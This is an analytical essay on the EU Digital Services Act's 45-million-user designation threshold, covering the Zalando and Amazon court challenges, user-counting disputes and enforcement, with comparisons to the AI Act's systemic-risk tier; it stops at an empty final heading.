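# The EU's 45-million-user test for very large online platforms, and what it shows about the AI Act's systemic-risk tier

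## How the Digital Services Act selects services for direct Commission supervision

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, is the European Union's general law for companies that carry, store or publish other people's information online. It covers internet access providers, web hosts, app stores, marketplaces, social networks and search engines that serve people in the EU, wherever the company is based. National regulators supervise most of these services. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, directly supervises a few, which have heavier duties. Its public list held 28 of them when last updated on 6 November 2026. Selection depends on size alone. If at least 45 million people in the EU use a service in an average month, the Commission must designate it as a "very large online platform" (VLOP) or a "very large online search engine" (VLOSE).

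The rule directs limited supervisory capacity first to the services thought to matter most. The EU's AI Act of 2024 has a comparable upper tier for general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs there if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps used to measure computation. The Commission also supervises that tier, through its AI Office, and has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026.

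### Platforms, search engines and the layers of duty

The DSA's widest category, the "intermediary service", covers transmission over a network, temporary caching, and hosting, which means storing information at a user's request. An online platform is a hosting service that also spreads this information to the public at the user's request. A private cloud folder is therefore only hosting, while a social network, a video-sharing site or a marketplace with outside sellers is a platform. The definition excludes publishing that is a minor, inseparable part of another service, such as the comments section of an online newspaper. It also excludes posts in a group where a person decides whom to admit, because "the public" means a potentially unlimited audience.

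An online search engine is an intermediary service that accepts queries on any subject, searches, in principle, all websites or all websites in one language, and returns results in any format.

Duties accumulate from one layer to the next:

| Layer | Main duties added at this layer |
|---|---|
| All intermediary services | Contact points, clear terms and conditions, a yearly report on content moderation |
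| Hosting services | A way for anyone to report illegal content, reasons for each removal, reports to police of suspected crimes that threaten life or safety |
| Online platforms | A complaints system, outside dispute settlement, priority for "trusted flaggers" of illegal content, no manipulative design, labelled advertising, an explanation of recommendations, protection of minors |
| Marketplaces | Identity checks on traders, spot checks on products, warnings to buyers of illegal goods |
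| Designated VLOPs and VLOSEs | Systemic risk assessment and mitigation, audits, data access, an advertising archive, a supervisory fee |

Small companies (broadly, those with fewer than 50 staff and turnover of no more than €10 million) are exempt from nearly all the obligations in the platform and marketplace layers. Designation removes that exemption, so a ten-person firm with 45 million users would have to meet the full set of obligations.

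### From a user number to a designation

The test in Article 33 counts "average monthly active recipients" in the EU. A person becomes an active recipient of a platform by posting on it or seeing content it hosts, even without an account or a click. For a search engine, the person must have entered a query and seen results. Providers should count each person once across website and app where they can, and may leave out bots, but the law does not require them to track individuals to do this. When the German fashion retailer Zalando challenged its designation in court, the main dispute was over whom to count.

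Every platform and search engine, unless it qualifies as small, must publish its average monthly number of EU users over the past six months, and update it at least every six months. The first figures were due on 17 February 2023. The European Commission, or the Digital Services Coordinator (the lead regulator that each member state appoints under the DSA), may request an updated figure and an explanation of how it was calculated at any time, for example when a service is growing fast. A coordinator that has reason to think a service has reached the 45-million-user threshold must tell the Commission.

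The Commission then decides whether to designate the service, after consulting the member state where the provider has its main establishment or taking account of what that state's coordinator has reported. It may rely on the published number, on figures it has requested, or on any other information available to it. If it relies on anything beyond the published number, it must first give the provider ten working days to comment. It can designate a service even if the provider fails to publish a number or to reply. The Commission notifies the provider of its decision and publishes the service's name in the EU's Official Journal. The heavier duties start four months after notification.

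Leaving the tier takes longer than entering it. The Commission must end a designation once the service has stayed below 45 million users for an uninterrupted year, and the duties lapse four months later. The Commission has ended one designation this way, that of the adult site Stripchat, in May 2025.

The procedure does not assess how dangerous a service is. Under Article 33, the Commission "shall" designate a service with at least 45 million users, even if the service can show its risks are low, and has no power to designate a smaller one whose risks look high.

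Article 33 allows the Commission to set a binding method for counting users, but Marie-José Garot, in *On the importance of "average monthly active recipients" (AMAR)*, observed in 2026 that it had still not done so and had issued only guidance, in January 2023. Companies have therefore counted in their own ways, as the Commission's list shows. Booking.com appears only as "above 45" million, while LinkedIn has 45.2 million logged-in users and, separately, 132.5 million logged-out visits. Pornhub's entry is based on the Commission's own determination. The reported figures range from 45 million for the adult site XNXX to 416.6 million for YouTube, so services in the same tier differ in reach by up to a factor of nine.

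### Where the 45 million comes from and what would move it

The 45-million-user threshold is a tenth of the EU's population. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Impact Assessment* (2020), which accompanied the proposal for the law, already defined very large platforms as those reaching at least 10% of people in the EU each month. In recital 76 of the final text, the European Parliament and Council called the figure an "operational threshold" for significant reach. They did not explain there why a platform's risks become systemic at this round share of the population rather than at a twentieth or a fifth.

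The Commission can change the 45-million threshold only if the EU's population rises or falls by at least 5% from its 2020 level. It must then reset the threshold to 10% of the current population, rounded to a whole million. From a base of about 450 million, a 5% rise would be about 22.5 million people and would lift the threshold to 47 million. By October 2025 the EU had gained 2.7 million people since 2020, roughly an eighth of that increase.

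This makes the threshold very stable, so companies and officials can plan around it. It also means the Commission cannot raise the threshold just because too many services have crossed it, even if its caseload grows as people come to use more large services each month.

The EU-wide count also means that a platform used in a single country can reach the threshold only in Germany, France, Italy or Spain, the only member states with more than 45 million inhabitants. A platform that everyone in Poland used daily, but nobody used elsewhere, would stay below the threshold and under national supervision, however much it influenced Polish elections.

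### What designation brings

The central duty is a risk assessment, due when the obligations begin and at least yearly after that. The provider must look for "systemic risks" arising from the design of its service, from its algorithms, or from the way people use it. Article 34 groups these under four heads:

- the spread of illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights;
- harm to civic debate, elections and public security;
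- harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being.

The provider must also assess the risks before it launches any feature likely to have a critical effect on them. It must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it finds, for instance by changing its recommendation system, moderation staffing or age checks.

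The provider pays an independent auditor to check its compliance every year, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor's opinion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. After either of the last two, the provider has a month to explain how it will act on the auditor's recommendations, or why it will not.

Designated services must also give regulators, on request, the data needed to check compliance and explanations of how their algorithms work. Academic researchers vetted by a national coordinator can obtain data to study systemic risks. The provider must keep a public, searchable archive of the advertisements it shows, including who paid and which groups they targeted, until a year after each advertisement last ran. Platforms must offer at least one version of each recommendation system that does not profile the user. The provider must have an independent compliance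 team with direct access to top management. In a crisis such as a war or a pandemic, the Commission can order a provider to take temporary measures if the board of national coordinators recommends it. Each designated service pays a yearly supervisory fee in proportion to its users, capped at 0.05% of the provider's worldwide net income. The Commission's method for setting the fee led to separate litigation.

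Which authority supervises a provider depends on the layer of duties involved. The member state where the provider has its main establishment (its home state) normally has exclusive power over it. The Commission has exclusive power over the top-tier duties. The Commission and the home state share power over all the other DSA duties of a designated service, but once the Commission opens a case, the home state can no longer act on that conduct.

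The upper tier matters because the services are concentrated in a few home states. On the Commission's list, 17 of the 28 services come under the Irish coordinator, six under the Dutch one, two under the Czech one, and one each under those of Luxembourg, Germany and Cyprus. Without the upper tier, the regulator in Ireland, a country of about five million people, would be the main supervisor of Google, Meta, TikTok, X and ChatGPT for the whole EU.

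### The enforcement ladder

Investigations usually begin with a request for information. The Commission can make the request informally or by binding decision, and can send it to auditors and other third parties as well as to the provider. A company that gives wrong or misleading answers risks a fine of up to 1% of its annual income or worldwide turnover. The Commission can also interview people who consent, inspect premises, and order a company to keep documents. It can use all of these powers before making a formal accusation.

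If the Commission suspects a breach, it can next adopt a decision opening formal proceedings. If users face urgent and serious damage, it can order interim measures based on a prima facie finding that the company has broken the law. The DSA sets no deadline for finishing proceedings, but the Commission's power to fine lapses five years after the breach ends. Each investigative step restarts the five-year period, though the total cannot normally exceed ten years.

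Before it can find a breach, the Commission must send the company preliminary findings, which set out its objections and the measures it is considering. The company gets at least 14 days to reply and has access to the case file. The board of national coordinators also gives its view. The Commission may base its final decision only on objections the company has had a chance to answer.

The Commission can end proceedings in three ways. It may close the case for lack of a breach. It may accept binding commitments from the company without deciding whether there was a breach, as it did with TikTok in 2024. The Commission opened proceedings over the TikTok Lite app on 22 April, the company suspended the disputed functions within days, and its commitments became binding on 5 August. Finally, the Commission may adopt a non-compliance decision, order the company to fix the breach and, if the breach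 was intentional or negligent, fine the provider up to 6% of its total worldwide turnover in the previous year.

A company fined for breaching the top-tier duties must also submit an action plan that includes an independent audit. The board then has a month to comment on the plan, and the Commission has another month to accept or reject it.

A company that continues to defy the Commission can face daily penalties, but the Act's wording leaves the cap unclear. The law professor Steve Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, reads it as 5% of annual worldwide turnover for each day. Article 76 can also be read as 5% of average *daily* turnover, which is the figure Article 52 clearly uses in the parallel rule for national authorities. For the same €10 billion company, the cap would be €500 million a day on the first reading and about €1.4 million a day on the second. The second is much more likely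 to be correct. As a last resort, a national court can temporarily restrict access to the service if a breach amounts to a crime that threatens people's lives or safety.

### Why the threshold is triage

Lawmakers gave three reasons for the upper tier: a service with very wide reach can do damage on a scale that a smaller one cannot, its breaches may be especially hard to detect and fix, and the Commission can build up the expertise for that work in one place. They also brought the upper tier's rules into force early because they said these risks needed attention "as a matter of priority".

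The 45-million-user threshold determines which companies must assess their own risks, pay an auditor and open their data, and which ones the Commission may hold to those duties. The Commission then chooses whom to investigate, and recital 139 gives it a "margin of discretion" in doing so. The enforcement record has no entry for Wikipedia after its designation in April 2023, while TikTok's entries run to November 2026. Because the Commission has this discretion, a crude threshold does less harm than it might.

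Under the Digital Services Act, providers assess the severity and probability of systemic risks only after their services are designated. If a large service turns out to be fairly harmless, its provider has done some unnecessary compliance work and paid a fee. But no authority can require a systemic risk assessment under Article 34 for a service below the user threshold, even if it turns out to be dangerous. A national regulator can still enforce the ordinary platform duties, but the Commission cannot use its discretion to designate a service below the threshold.

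### The Commission's review of November 2025

The lawmakers were unsure enough of the threshold to order an early check on it. The European Commission published the resulting *Report on the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* on 17 November 2025 as COM(2025) 708. By then the Commission had adopted 25 designation decisions, 23 for platforms and two for search engines, and had withdrawn one. It adopted the first 19 together in April 2023. It designated three adult sites that December, then the marketplaces Shein and Temu and a fourth adult site, XNXX, between April and July 2024.

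The threshold captured 25 services, more than the 2020 impact assessment had expected. The Commission's review does not repeat the earlier estimate or show how large the difference was. The Commission welcomed both the higher number and the range of services captured: social media, marketplaces, app stores, search engines and adult sites. It concluded that the threshold had met its purpose and was "well calibrated to capture those services that may cause systemic societal harms".

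That verdict is stronger than the evidence supports. The Commission was reviewing its own work, since it had proposed the threshold, makes the designations and runs the enforcement, and it announced at the outset that it did not intend to reopen the law. The count was higher than forecast, which could mean that the test picks up new risks well, or that it is wider than its designers thought. A comparison of the harm caused by services just below and just above 45 million users would help show which, but the review contains none, and all its examples come from above the threshold.

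Temu and Shein are the best of those examples. Neither offered an intermediary service in the EU when lawmakers adopted the DSA. Temu opened there in April 2023 and had about 93.7 million monthly users by October 2024. Shein, previously only a retailer, let in outside sellers in June 2023 and reported 108 million users in February 2024. The Commission designated Shein in April 2024 and Temu at the end of May, and cited both as proof that the process is fast. The process did adapt to companies that nobody had in mind in 2022 and that a fixed list of names would have missed, but its speed is more doubtful. Shein already had more than twice the threshold number of users when it reported its figure, and its heavier duties began only in late August 2024, over a year after it became a marketplace.

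The Commission was more cautious about the definitions of platform and search engine. It noted that services increasingly mix functions inside and outside those categories, that some AI systems might qualify, and that it might need to revisit its conclusion in the full evaluation due by 17 November 2027. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT, with 159.1 million monthly users, as a very large online search engine.

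## Zalando and the question of who counts as a user

The Commission designated the first 19 services on 25 April 2023, including Zalando, a Berlin-based online fashion and beauty shop. Zalando sued two months later, arguing in a statement of 27 June 2023 that the Commission had overlooked that it was mostly a retailer, and that it posed no "systemic risk" of spreading harmful or illegal content. The General Court, which first hears challenges to Commission decisions, dismissed the case on 3 September 2025 in the first judgment on a designation. According to eucrim's summary of the proceedings, *Case T-348/23*, the German e-commerce association bevh intervened for Zalando, while the European Parliament, the Council and a civil-society group, the European Information Society Institute, supported the Commission.

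### Two businesses on one website

Zalando itself sells some of the products on its site, under the name Zalando Retail. Outside sellers offer the rest through its Partner Programme. Both kinds of product can appear on the same page.

Only Zalando's Partner Programme is an "online platform". Through it, Zalando publishes product descriptions and photographs from outside sellers. According to *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, all the information in Zalando Retail comes from Zalando, so the company hosts nothing for anyone else there.

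Both sides accepted that the retail half was not a platform, but Zalando argued that the Partner Programme was not one either, because Zalando edits and adds to what its partners send. It relied on *L'Oréal v eBay*, a 2011 judgment in which the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that a company is not an "intermediary" if it plays an active role that gives it knowledge or control of its customers' data.

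The General Court rejected this, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's case-law digest for August and September 2025. *L'Oréal* concerned when a host escapes liability for illegal material that its users post. The DSA has replaced those conditions, which came from an older directive, with its own liability rules, so the "active role" test does not help to define a platform. The DSA does not exclude a host that rewrites what it hosts, and the information still comes at least partly from the sellers. A product listing also counts as "information", since the DSA's definition of illegal content covers offers of counterfeit or unsafe goods.

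If Zalando had won this point, a marketplace could have left the upper tier by rewriting its sellers' listings. The companies with the most control over what buyers see would then have had the fewest duties.

### From 83 million users to 31 million

On 17 February 2023 Zalando published a figure of 83.341 million average monthly active recipients for the whole site. It argued that the Partner Programme had far fewer. Partner products made up 37% of the value of everything sold on the site, so Zalando assigned 37% of the users to the programme:

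83.341 million × 0.37 = 30.836 million

The threshold of 45 million lies between the two figures, so the choice of method decided the case.

The General Court held that sales were the wrong measure because the DSA counts people who see information that the platform hosts. A customer who looks at several partners' jackets and then buys one sold by Zalando itself has used the platform, even though the purchase isn't included in the 37%.

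Suppose that 37% of the products on display come from partners and that each product a visitor sees is a random draw. If every visitor saw one product a month, 37% would see a partner's product, which gives Zalando's own figure of 30.8 million. If every visitor saw two, 60% would see at least one partner product, or about 50 million people, which is above the 45-million threshold. With five products, it would be 90%, or 75 million. These numbers are only illustrative, because real visitors do not browse at random and a share of sales value is not a share of listings, but most people who open a clothing site see more than two products in a month.

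For the Partner Programme to fall below 45 million users, at least 38.3 million of Zalando's visitors, or 46%, would have had to go a month without seeing any partner products.

### Who has to do the measuring

Zalando told the court that it could not separate the people who had seen partner content from those who had not. Zalando's page design was part of the reason. When Zalando and a partner sold the same item, the site showed one product page with one set of pictures and text, and shoppers learned who the seller was only after choosing a size or other specification.

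The General Court held that the Commission could therefore presume that all 83.341 million had seen partner content. The law firm A&L Goodbody pointed out in *Zalando v Commission* (2025) that Zalando could have counted only the people who saw third-party content if it had a reliable way of doing so. In practice, the Commission may start from the total that the company publishes, without measuring exposure itself, and the company has to show which visitors to subtract.

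It makes sense to put the burden on the provider, which holds the server logs and designs the pages. The Commission sees neither unless it asks. If uncertainty worked in the provider's favour, a company could stay below the threshold by making it impossible to tell its own products from its partners'.

Zalando's objection is still serious. An authority that imposes duties on a company normally has to prove the facts that trigger them. The DSA also says that providers need not track individuals to count them, yet under this ruling a provider that has not recorded who saw what must accept the highest possible figure. Taken literally, the presumption is almost certainly false, since some of the 83 million must have seen only Zalando's own goods. It is defensible here because the margin is large. The Commission needed only 54% of visitors to have seen partner content, which was a safe inference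 given the shared product pages. The inference would be much less safe for a site with 50 million visitors and a small, separate section for outside sellers, where the count would fall to the threshold if a tenth of visitors stayed away from that section.

A company can respond by changing its site, for example by giving partner goods their own section and counting the people who enter it. The same problem arises for any service that is only partly a platform, and the Commission later faced it with WhatsApp and ChatGPT. *Between Search and Platform* (2026) argued that if ChatGPT were a platform, everyone who submitted a prompt would count as a user, even for a single private question.

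### What makes a recipient "active"

Seeing hosted content is enough to make someone an active recipient, and the General Court applied that definition broadly. As Garot explains, a provider may not leave out people who:

- have no account;
- have bought nothing;
- have been inactive for some time;
- have refused cookies;
- came through an app.

A provider may exclude accidental visits in which the person did not really see any hosted content. The court accepted that the minimum length of a visit could range from 3 to 45 seconds, depending on the type of service and how people use it. The choice of minimum could determine whether the Commission has to designate a service with slightly more than 45 million monthly visitors, but it hardly matters for a much larger service.

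Zalando also disputed which users count as being in the EU. The German text of the DSA refers to recipients with their "Sitz", or domicile, in the EU, but the law does not define that word. The court compared the other language versions and concluded that only a person's location when viewing the content matters, which is how Zalando itself had counted. The count therefore includes an American tourist who opens the site in Paris but not a French citizen who opens it in New York.

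### When overcounting does harm

Zalando argued that the DSA's counting rules allow companies to report too few users, for example when visitors refuse cookies. The General Court read the law as allowing only overcounts. A provider may report too high a number if it cannot recognise repeat visitors or filter out bots without further tracking, but it may not leave out real people because they are hard to count.

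The court did not see the resulting overestimates as a problem. According to Garot, it reasoned that designation depends on whether a service is above the threshold, not on the exact number of users. For example, Amazon had published only that its store had more than 45 million users, which was all the Commission needed to know, according to *Amazon EU Sarl* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment on the company's separate fundamental-rights challenge.

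For the largest services the court is clearly right, even when the errors in their user counts are very large. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) compared the national user figures that platforms publish with the number of possible users. YouTube reported 47 million users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. Even counting 8.5 million businesses and 2 million monthly foreign tourists as possible users, the study found 1.65 reported users for every possible one. If YouTube's EU total of 416.6 million were inflated by a factor of 2.6, the ratio of its Dutch figure to the Dutch population, the true total would still be about 160 million, well above the 45 million threshold.

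Near the 45-million threshold, counting people twice can decide whether a service is designated. Suppose two services each have 40 million individual visitors. One requires a login, recognises people across their devices and reports 40 million users. The other allows anonymous browsing and cannot match a person's devices. If 30% of its visitors use both a phone and a laptop, it reports 52 million. The Commission must then designate it, although it has the same number of users as the first service and has collected less data about them.

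The adult site XNXX reported exactly 45 million users, so if it overcounted at all, its true audience was below the threshold. LinkedIn is probably well above the threshold, because its logged-in users alone slightly exceed it and the judgment does not let providers leave out people without accounts.

Zalando's own case is the most awkward for the court's reasoning. The disputed figure of 83 million was 2.7 times the one Zalando claimed, and the 45-million threshold fell between them. If 83 million overestimated the partner audience, the error was harmless only if the true number was also above 45 million. It very probably was, given how people shop, but the general proposition that overcounting does no harm doesn't establish that.

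The court's position is easier to defend by comparing the effects of undercounting and overcounting. Suppose a service has 60 million visitors and 30% of them refuse cookies. If it could ignore those people, it would report 42 million and escape the upper tier, and no authority could then require it to assess its systemic risks. An overcounted service has to pay for audits and a supervisory fee it should not owe, and may find it harder to leave the tier. Those are real burdens for one company, but they do less harm than leaving a very large service outside the tier because its provider measured badly.

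### Legal certainty and equal treatment

Zalando also asked the court to disregard the threshold itself as unlawful, arguing first that the rules on counting users were too vague. EU law requires rules to be clear and precise, but not to remove every doubt. The General Court found that the DSA met this standard, because services differ too much for one detailed formula and each provider is responsible for choosing a reliable method that does not undercount.

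As A&L Goodbody noted, the court was not persuaded by two facts that seemed to help Zalando. The Commission had never used its power to set a binding counting method, and the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest technology companies, gives much more detailed guidance on a similar count of users. A&L Goodbody concluded that the judgment took pressure off the Commission to set a method. The pressure returned a week later, on 10 September 2025, when the same court ruled in disputes over the supervisory fee that the count must mean the same thing throughout the DSA and that the Commission had to set its method for the fee in a delegated act, a more formal type of legislation.

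Zalando's chief executive, Robert Gentz, told the *Financial Times* that the Commission had designated Zalando "on the basis of visitors" and others "on the basis of users", according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. A company that counts everyone who opens its site will report a higher figure than an equally popular one that counts only account holders. The General Court answered the equal-treatment plea by saying that if other providers count wrongly, they are breaking the DSA, and their breach does not make the law defective.

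This is legally sound, since one company cannot escape a rule by pointing to others who break it, but it does not make the figures comparable. Zalando had published an honest total nearly twice the threshold, and a competitor that read the rules more narrowly might never have attracted the Commission's attention. The Commission can investigate a published figure, but it has to suspect a problem first.

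### The case for judging risk directly

Zalando's remaining complaint was that counting users does not account for what a service does. The EU principle of equal treatment forbids treating different situations alike without good reason, and the principle of proportionality limits a measure to what is suitable and necessary for its aim. Zalando argued that the threshold violated both principles, and that the law should have used a "qualitative" test based on the nature of a platform and the risks it creates.

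This argument has considerable merit. Zalando sells clothes and cosmetics, and it selects the companies that may sell alongside it. It told heise online, in *Classification as VLOP*, that this curated model posed no systemic risk. Yet it has to assess its effects on elections, public security and gender-based violence under the same article as YouTube and TikTok. The user count also has little to do with the source of the risk. If Zalando closed the Partner Programme, it could keep all 83 million visitors and would have no platform duties. It is in the tier because it hosts vetted sellers, who account for a minority of its sales, and because the count includes an audience that comes largely for something else.

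The court first considered marketplaces in general. Zalando had not disputed that marketplaces, especially those that do not select their sellers, can help people sell dangerous or illegal goods. Zalando's care in choosing partners so far did not rule out that such goods might reach a large part of the EU's population in future. Lawmakers had therefore made no "manifest error" in covering marketplaces. It did not matter that some of the risks listed in the DSA have nothing to do with shopping, as long as others do.

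This part of the answer is a weak response to Zalando's circumstances. Any company might become careless later, so no evidence about its present conduct could show that it did not belong in the tier. Garot reads the judgment as accepting that some kinds of platform, such as social media, may pose greater risks than marketplaces.

The court's argument about administration is stronger. Assessing each platform's nature and risks before designating it would be slow and costly, delaying the duties and using up resources that the Commission needs for supervision. A qualitative test would therefore serve the law's aims less well than a count. Zalando's dispute over a single number took more than two years in court, and a dispute over whether a shop is dangerous would involve far more evidence. Zalando must assess its risks every year, but if they are as low as it says, it should have little to fix,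 because the DSA requires measures in proportion to the risks that a provider finds.

This reasoning does not really address a middle course, in which the law would keep 45 million users as a presumption and let a company rebut it by proving that its risks are low. The duties would apply in the meantime, so this would cause no delay, but it would still take up Commission staff time because most large companies would probably try to rebut it. The AI Act uses this kind of rebuttable presumption for its computing threshold. The General Court only had to decide whether the user count was "manifestly" unsuitable. That test leaves lawmakers a wide choice, so passing it does not make the count the best available rule.

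### The appeal

Zalando appealed on 13 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Zalando filed appeal before Court of Justice of the European Union*. The case, C-724/25 P, is now before the Court of Justice, which reviews only points of law. MLex's *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal* (2026) summarised the six grounds. Zalando argues that it is not an online platform and that the General Court misapplied the rules on hosting. It says the General Court wrongly presumed that users had seen partner content and so reversed the burden of proof. It also alleges breaches of its rights of defence and of legal certainty.

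The Sunday Guardian quoted the company as saying that the judgment rests on an "overly broad and incorrect interpretation of what third party content is" and would bring nearly every online service under the rules. That overstates the effect, because the rules still don't cover a shop that sells only its own goods, and a marketplace needs at least 45 million users to fall into the upper tier.

The Council scheduled the appeal for a meeting of member states' representatives on 18 March 2026 (Council of the European Union, *Case before the Court of Justice of the European Union*, 2026). The case was apparently still pending in early December 2026, and Zalando's designation remains in force during the appeal.

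If the Court of Justice rejects only the presumption, the Commission will have to collect evidence of how many people see partner products, and Zalando will probably still be above the threshold. If the Court instead decides that a shop that edits its partners' listings is not a platform, Zalando will lose its designation regardless of its user numbers, and other marketplaces will have a reason to start editing their partners' listings.

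## Amazon and the question of whether size can stand in for risk

Unlike Zalando, Amazon did not dispute its user count. In February 2023 it reported that its store had more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, and in March it raised no objection when the Commission found that the store met the test for designation. On 5 July 2023 it sued to challenge the test itself, arguing that a law placing every marketplace of that size in the upper tier, however safe, violates the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. In *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025), the General Court dismissed the whole case on 19 November.

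Amazon had to make this argument indirectly, through a plea of illegality. This plea allows a company that asks the EU courts to annul a decision addressed to it to argue that the law behind the decision is invalid. The Commission replied that Amazon was really attacking the upper-tier duties in Articles 34 to 43, and that the designation decision did not rest on those articles. The General Court ruled the plea admissible because the decision applied the threshold in Article 33, and Amazon was attacking that threshold because it triggers those duties.

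### What makes a risk "systemic"

In financial regulation, a systemic risk is usually one that can spread from a failing bank to others because banks depend on each other. Amazon argued that marketplaces do not depend on each other or on social networks, so they form no system and cannot pose systemic risks. The General Court held that the DSA is about risks to "society as a whole" that could affect a significant part of the EU's population, which a marketplace can create on its own.

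Lawyers disagree about how far the judgment departs from banking law. Andrea Palumbo, in *What makes a risk "systemic"?*, reads it as a break with the financial model, which centres on links between companies. On this reading, such links matter under the DSA only if they add to a risk's scale and impact. Catalin Gabriel Stanescu (2026), in *Amazon, systemic risk, and the Digital Services Act*, replies that the court rejected only one use of the comparison with banking, because the DSA, like banking supervision, still picks out large companies and acts before harm occurs. Both accept that reach is now central to the definition. A user count therefore measures one part of systemic risk directly, but not the likelihood or severity of harm to users.

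Amazon next argued that its store poses little danger to elections, public health or children's rights, because the advertisements and customer comments there mostly concern products. The court pointed to Amazon's own advertising rules, which ban political campaigning, religious advocacy and pictures of children cycling without helmets, as confirmation that people could use the site to spread such material. This is weak evidence, because a ban shows that a problem is conceivable without showing that it is common, and any careful company would have similar rules that could be used against it.

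The court's reasoning was stronger on dangerous and illegal goods. Amazon conceded that these could appear on marketplaces, but said they were more likely on small ones because large companies protect their reputations. It also said that dangerous products would not spread faster on a larger site, but the court found no evidence for this and added that a larger audience means more people can buy the product.

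Both sides could be right. Suppose one in 100 users of a marketplace with 5 million users comes across an unsafe product each month, compared with one in 1,000 on a marketplace with 100 million. The small site is ten times as dangerous per user, but it exposes 50,000 people and the large one exposes 100,000. With 20 times the users, the large site would have to be more than 20 times as safe to expose fewer people. Size is therefore a good proxy for risk when services differ greatly in reach, but a poor one near the threshold, where a site with 50 million users exposes fewer people than a site with 40 million if it is 25% safer. The judgment contains no such rates for real marketplaces.

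### The Charter claims

Amazon relied on five Charter rights, and the court found an interference with three of them.

| Right | Amazon's objection | The court's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom to conduct a business | The cost and disruption of the upper-tier duties | An interference, justified by consumer protection |
| Property | The same duties | No interference shown; administrative burdens do not take the platform away from its owner |
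| Equal treatment | The same duties as social networks, but heavier ones than retailers and smaller marketplaces | No breach; the distinctions were not arbitrary |
| Freedom of expression | Having to offer recommendations that do not profile the user | An interference with Amazon's commercial speech, justified because it may still offer profiled recommendations as well |
| Private life, including business confidentiality | The public advertising archive and researchers' access to data | An interference, justified by the limits on what Amazon must disclose and to whom |

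The outcome depended heavily on the standard of review. As in Zalando's case, the court left lawmakers broad discretion and would overturn the threshold only if it was "manifestly inappropriate" for its purpose. Under that test, Amazon could not win its business-freedom claim merely by showing that a less burdensome rule existed.

The court applied a stricter test to Amazon's confidentiality claim, asking whether the interference went beyond what was strictly necessary, but Amazon still lost. Advertising brought in only 7% of its revenue, and the archive does not reveal how many sales an advertisement produced. The court also said that individual advertisers who wanted to keep their names out of the archive could set up a company. That may be reasonable for a trader selling kitchenware, but adult sites already had cases pending in which publishing an advertiser's name might put that person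 at risk.

Amazon also lost because its evidence was weak. Neither Amazon nor bevh, the e-commerce association that had also supported Zalando, estimated the cost of the changes to Amazon's computer systems. Amazon's economic study relied partly on research from 1953, which the court doubted applied to online platforms. *Amazon v Commission*, a 2025 commentary by Stephen King and Van Standen for A&L Goodbody, concludes that future challengers will need compelling evidence as well as a good argument.

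The court's best reasoning was its answer to Amazon's equal-treatment argument, that a marketplace should not bear duties that a retailer of the same size does not. Unlike a retailer, a marketplace publishes other people's information, and the DSA shields it from liability for illegal listings it does not know about and does not require it to search for them. A very large marketplace can therefore spread illegal offers without knowing or being liable, and the upper-tier duties partly make up for that protection. This reasoning fits Amazon, which has several million sellers, better than Zalando, which chooses its partners.

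### A threshold that no company can rebut

Amazon also proposed a compromise that the Zalando judgment had not really addressed. The 45-million-user threshold would remain as a presumption, but companies could rebut it, as they can under the Digital Markets Act. Amazon said so few services reach the threshold that checking them individually would cost the Commission little compared with what designation costs the companies.

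The court considered this proposal together with one for a "qualitative" test of each platform's social and economic effects. It answered much as it had answered Zalando, that the alternatives would delay the duties and use up the Commission's resources. Neither Amazon nor bevh had disputed the extra time and cost.

That is a stronger argument against the qualitative test than against a presumption, because under a presumption the duties could apply while the Commission considered an objection. The Commission would still have to spend staff time on objections. At least five companies have gone to court over their designations, and more would probably object if that were cheaper than a lawsuit. Amazon had asked the court to weigh this burden against the companies' costs, but it did not.

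### What a delay is worth

The design of any rebuttal route would matter a great deal, because even a company that eventually loses benefits from delay, as Amazon's case shows. Suing does not suspend an EU decision, so on 6 July 2023 Amazon asked the General Court to suspend until judgment its duties to offer recommendations without profiling and to compile and publish an archive of its advertisements. The duties were due to start on 25 August, according to Agence Europe's *Amazon goes to EU General Court to challenge Commission's designation of it* (2023). The court granted a temporary stay on 28 July while it considered the request.

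An applicant for a suspension must show that it has a serious legal argument and that waiting for the final judgment would cause it serious and irreparable harm. The judge may then weigh the applicant's interests against opposing ones. In *Amazon Services Europe v Commission*, an order of 27 September 2023, the President of the General Court applied these conditions and reached opposite results on the two duties.

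Amazon said that customers who opted out of personalised recommendations would have a worse experience, blame Amazon and shop elsewhere. It estimated the damage at between $500 million and $3.8 billion, but also argued that nobody could quantify it. The President replied that Amazon had just quantified it, and could claim the money back later if it won. The harm was also uncertain, since Amazon was free to explain to customers what they would lose by opting out.

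The archive was different because a later victory for Amazon could not undo the disclosure. At this stage the President had to assume that the information was confidential, as Amazon claimed. Competitors would learn how long campaigns ran, how many people they reached and whom they targeted. The President suspended the duty to publish the archive, though Amazon still had to compile it.

The Commission appealed. In *Commission v Amazon Services Europe* (27 March 2024), the Vice-President of the Court of Justice set the suspension aside because the General Court's President had relied on a submission from Amazon about confidentiality without giving the Commission a chance to answer it. The Vice-President then reconsidered Amazon's request and refused it. According to the Court's press release, which IEU Monitoring reproduced, a suspension might allow an online environment that threatened fundamental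 rights "to persist or develop", and this outweighed Amazon's "material interests".

Amazon had gained seven months, from late August 2023 to late March 2024. If the suspension had lasted until the judgment, it would have gained almost 27 months on a claim it lost. When the court ruled, nearly 20 months after the suspension ended, it found that Amazon had still produced no evidence that the archive made its store less attractive to advertisers.

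If filing a rebuttal automatically suspended the duties, any large service could get the delay that Amazon had to win from a judge, and most would have reason to do so. If the duties stayed in force while the Commission reviewed the rebuttal, a company with a hopeless case would gain only the chance that the Commission might make a mistake. The danger of delay is therefore a reason to design the rebuttal process carefully, and only the burden on Commission staff counts against having one at all.

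### Convenience against risk

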